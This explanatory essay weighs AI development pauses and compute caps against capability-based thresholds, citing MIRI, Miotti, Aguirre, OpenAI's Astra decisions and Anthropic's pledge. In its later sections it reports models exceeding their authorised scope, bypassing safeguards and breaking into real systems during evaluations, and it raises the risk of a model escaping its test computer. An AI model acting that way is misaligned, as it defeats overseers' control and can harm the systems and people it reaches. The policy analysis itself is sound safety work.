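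A driver can stop her own car and lose only a few minutes, but an AI developer who stops may be overtaken. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a halt would sacrifice useful abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Bostrom's comparison with a risky operation is relevant because delay can also do harm, as it would for a driver with a dying passenger.

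Halting AI development until the risks are better understood works only if that understanding improves during the halt. Scher and colleagues expect the improvement to come mostly from alignment research. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and an established consensus that the methods work. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that can last for decades.

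Even if all five premises hold, they support stopping at the present level rather than going back to 10^24 FLOP. If exceeding the safe level causes harm immediately, retreating from a level that has proved safe only gives up benefits.

The case for going back depends mainly on algorithmic progress, which uses up the 500-fold margin below Grok 4's run. MIRI imagined the agreement would take effect in one to two years. After two years of threefold annual improvement, the margin would be about 56-fold. That would last another 3.7 years at the same rate, or 22 years if a ban on research slowed progress to 1.2-fold a year. A halt lasting decades therefore needs the research ban as well as the low limit.

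### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues argue against delaying a pause until governments can see the danger more clearly, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would require more intrusive rules. During the delay, chips would spread and states might build secret facilities.

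The usual case for waiting is that a halt preserves the choice to continue later. Another reason to wait is that continuing may remove the choice to halt. The value of being able to halt later depends on how quickly chips spread, and governments could preserve part of that value by tracking chips now, without lowering any limit.

The ban on research is perhaps the hardest part to defend. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a compute limit would fail without the ban. Progress can come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress. Another kind of AI might need far less compute from the start, in which case the limit would offer little protection.

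Critics also worry that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could misuse parts of the agreement, but they think superintelligence would concentrate power much more, perhaps in the hands of 1 to 10 people. That is a reasonable reply to people who want no limit, but a weaker one to people who want a higher limit, which inspectors could enforce with less surveillance. MIRI notes that a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips.

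A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds argued that compute limits could not be enforced if 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, because one H100 could do the training in about 27 hours. The commenter concluded that no plan should depend on enforcing them. A cap is useful only if the safe total is at least as large as the smallest run that inspectors can detect, and MIRI already doubts that inspectors could reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s.

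Others might think the agreement too permissive, because it leaves existing chips in place. A country that broke the agreement could quickly start a large training run on those chips, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues say that they accepted this risk to keep current AI services available, and that they may not have found the best balance.

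The procedure for changing the limit also favours the existing one. If inaction poses a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China would be the Council's first members, each with a veto. Either could therefore block a permanent reduction, and while they argued, better methods would make the existing limit less strict.

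### Earlier and looser caps

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the threshold MIRI later suggested, and regulating those above 10^21 FLOP. The ban would cover possession and use as well as development, so it would have applied to GPT-4, which was already public. MIRI's agreement would leave such models in use.

Although the two caps use the same number, MIRI's is looser in effect. If methods improved threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 could match one of 9 × 10^24 from late 2023. That would make MIRI's cap effectively about nine times looser than Miotti's was when he wrote it. Miotti expected caps to loosen in this way and proposed a review at least once a year. An international agency could lift the ban only with compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence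 safely.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, proposes a much higher cap. The appendixes to his *Keep the Future Human* give the example of a 10^27 FLOP cap on training, with registration above 10^25 FLOP. An international agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if it judged this safe, for instance because developers could provide provable safety guarantees.

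| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Extra duties above | Ban relative to Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 500 times smaller |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 500 times smaller |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | twice as large |

Aguirre's cap allows one modest step beyond the largest known run. If Grok 4's level is treated as safe in the running example, moving to 10^27 carries a 9% chance of overshoot. That is just within a 10% tolerance, but the move is worthwhile under the expected-value rule only if D is less than about 0.3v. Someone who thinks the danger lies further away could still choose 10^27, since the expected-value rule gives exactly that limit for the optimistic expert's range of 10^26 to 10^32 when D is 2v.

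Aguirre also limits inference, to 10^20 FLOP per second, about 100,000 H100s at full speed. This partly closes the gap left by capping only training. Stricter hardware checks would begin at clusters of 10^18 FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s. A cluster that size would need 32 years to reach the training cap, so inspectors could ignore far more hardware than under MIRI's rule.

His method of counting compute is stricter than the usual one. If developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, he adds the large model's training compute to the small model's total, which most compute figures leave out. A small model trained this way from one that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore have a higher total than the original.

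### Triggers in law

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The 2023 US executive order on AI set one of 10^26 FLOP, and Keep the Future Human describes the order as requiring developers to register models above it. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A commenter on MIRI's post says that California's SB 53 also defines a frontier model by 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning.

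None of these laws bans a training run because of its size. The commenter thinks political feasibility determined the thresholds more than safety analysis did, and MIRI's reply broadly agrees. The thresholds do make some sense as a way to sort developers by budget. The European trigger is about half the size of GPT-4's training run, and the American one was about five times its size. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around $1 million. At the same price per FLOP, a run at the American trigger would cost about $100 million, and a developer with that much to spend can afford some testing.

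A simple example shows how much lower a trigger can be than a ban. Suppose an inspection costs 1, a safe model brings a benefit of 100, and a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000. Inspectors recognise half of the dangerous models and stop them. If p is the chance that a run would produce a dangerous model, then

- inspection is worthwhile if 0.5 × p × 1,000 > 1, so p must exceed 0.2%;
- a ban without inspection is better than no rule if p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 100, so p must exceed 9.1%.

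At the lower figure, inspectors would examine 499 safe models for every dangerous one, and the inspections would still be worth their cost. A ban that stopped 499 safe models to prevent a single dangerous one would lose almost 50 times as much as it saved. The same beliefs about danger can therefore justify both inspecting a run and allowing it to go ahead.

This depends on inspectors being able to recognise danger. If they identified only one dangerous model in 20, p would have to exceed 2% before inspection was worthwhile. A trigger that only adds a form to a database prevents nothing unless somebody acts on the information. A government therefore can't make up for weak tests just by lowering its trigger.

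### When a developer can't rule out a capability

AI companies mostly base their own thresholds on what a model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this practice to a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where 16 companies committed to define the points at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.

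OpenAI published its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can either find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

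Test results are uncertain, so a developer also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Raman and colleagues describe two options for tests of *uplift*, which is how much a model improves people's performance compared with using a tool such as internet search. The developer can check that the average estimate is below the threshold, or that the upper end of the confidence interval is below it.

Suppose the threshold is an improvement of 20 percentage points, and a study estimates 12 with a standard error of 5. The estimate is below the threshold, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is 12 + 1.645 × 5, or 20.2, so the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed it. With four times as many participants, the standard error would halve. If the estimate stayed at 12, the upper end would fall to 16.1, and the developer could treat the model as below the threshold.

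The stricter test is a kind of precautionary budget. A developer who uses it accepts about a 5% chance of clearing a model that is exactly at the threshold. It also gives developers a reason to test well, since an imprecise result leads to more restrictions. But the interval covers only chance variation between participants. If nobody in the study knew how to get the best from the model, a larger study would only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

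OpenAI followed this approach in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, with the safeguards for High biological and chemical capability. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements while it continued testing.

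OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents the early results for Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a different model, as signs of growing risk. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for deployment for two weeks. In this form of training, a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

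On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first it had placed at that level. This led to stronger safeguards for release instead of a permanent ban. The Critical level therefore works as a trigger for safeguards, although the pauses acted as temporary limits until those safeguards were ready.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If this means that the same work needs 1.2 times as much compute, the loss in the running example is about 0.08v. Provided the monitoring works, this is much better than lowering a limit by a factor of ten, where the loss is v.

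OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. Some revision is sensible, because much of the document dates from 2023. But a company that revises a threshold when its own model reaches it has an interest in the result. The Free Press Journal describes the changes as a tightening, and outsiders could better judge that description if OpenAI had fixed the criteria for revision beforehand.

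Some decisions to hold back a model depend on its behaviour rather than a capability threshold. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A very capable model could pass such tests while a weaker one failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, similarly divides the company's precautions by stage, including isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

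### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy once went beyond extra safeguards by pledging to pause development if the company couldn't make its models adequately safe. This was a limit based on capability and protection instead of FLOP. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

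The change makes the rule depend on what rivals do, since waiting is worth less if a rival who doesn't wait causes losses in the meantime. A company with a long lead can pause with little risk of this, but a company with no lead that pauses may lose its influence over what happens next and prevent little harm.

That reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company adopts it, none has to pause when several developers are close together, because none has a significant lead. The safeguard is therefore weakest when competition is most intense. MIRI proposes an enforced agreement between governments, and the conditional pledge does not remove the need for one.

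### Margins of safety

Raman and colleagues recommend that developers set capability thresholds some distance below the level they consider intolerable. They suggest acting when a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk (roughly, one that is more than detectable), before the increase becomes "severe". For models that anyone can download, they suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to the ability of a human expert, because a developer can't withdraw such a model after releasing it.

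They also advise against counting a model's guardrails when judging some of these thresholds. Users can often get around guardrails with cleverly worded requests, and further training can remove them. A developer who counts unreliable guardrails may conclude that a dangerous model is well below the threshold.

The margin serves the same purpose as a low risk tolerance, but Raman and colleagues don't derive its size from one. "Halfway to expert" could be a generous margin if ability improves slowly, but a thin one if the next training run reaches expert level. They defend "good, not perfect" thresholds by arguing that evidence is scarce and prevention matters more than precision. That is fair as a starting point, but a developer still has to find out how much a single run can improve a model's ability.

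The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the margin. Many developers measure *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed, because the baseline rises too. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original model. Raman and colleagues describe the same problem and add that comparisons with earlier releases are especially unsuitable for models that anyone can download.

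Ziosi and colleagues say capability thresholds also leave out much of what determines harm, such as who might attack and how well potential targets can defend themselves. Some companies do consider benefits; Meta, for example, pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments. But Ziosi and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions under such high uncertainty. They mention robust decision making as an alternative, but say its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

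### Limiting compute beforehand or testing afterwards

MIRI would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but only a compute limit can take effect before training begins. A capability test can identify a small model that is unexpectedly dangerous and clear a large one that isn't dangerous, and better algorithms don't make its threshold obsolete. But it requires a model to test, so it protects people only if training and testing that model are safe.

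Events in 2026 make that assumption harder to accept. The Free Press Journal describes several incidents in which models from leading laboratories bypassed safeguards during testing, and Anthropic found that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. These breaches were not catastrophes, but they show that a dangerous model can cause harm before anyone has decided whether to release it.

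Developers can reduce the problem by testing during training. In the running example, if they start from Grok 4's level and pause to test each time compute has grown fourfold, there is an 18% chance that the model crosses the threshold before the first test. If they test after every 1.5-fold increase, the chance is 5%. More frequent tests limit how far a run can go past the threshold before anyone notices, but they don't prevent the crossing. Detecting the crossing afterwards is good enough for an ability that does harm only after release, such as helping a novice make a weapon. It may not be enough for a model that can escape from the computer developers are testing it on.
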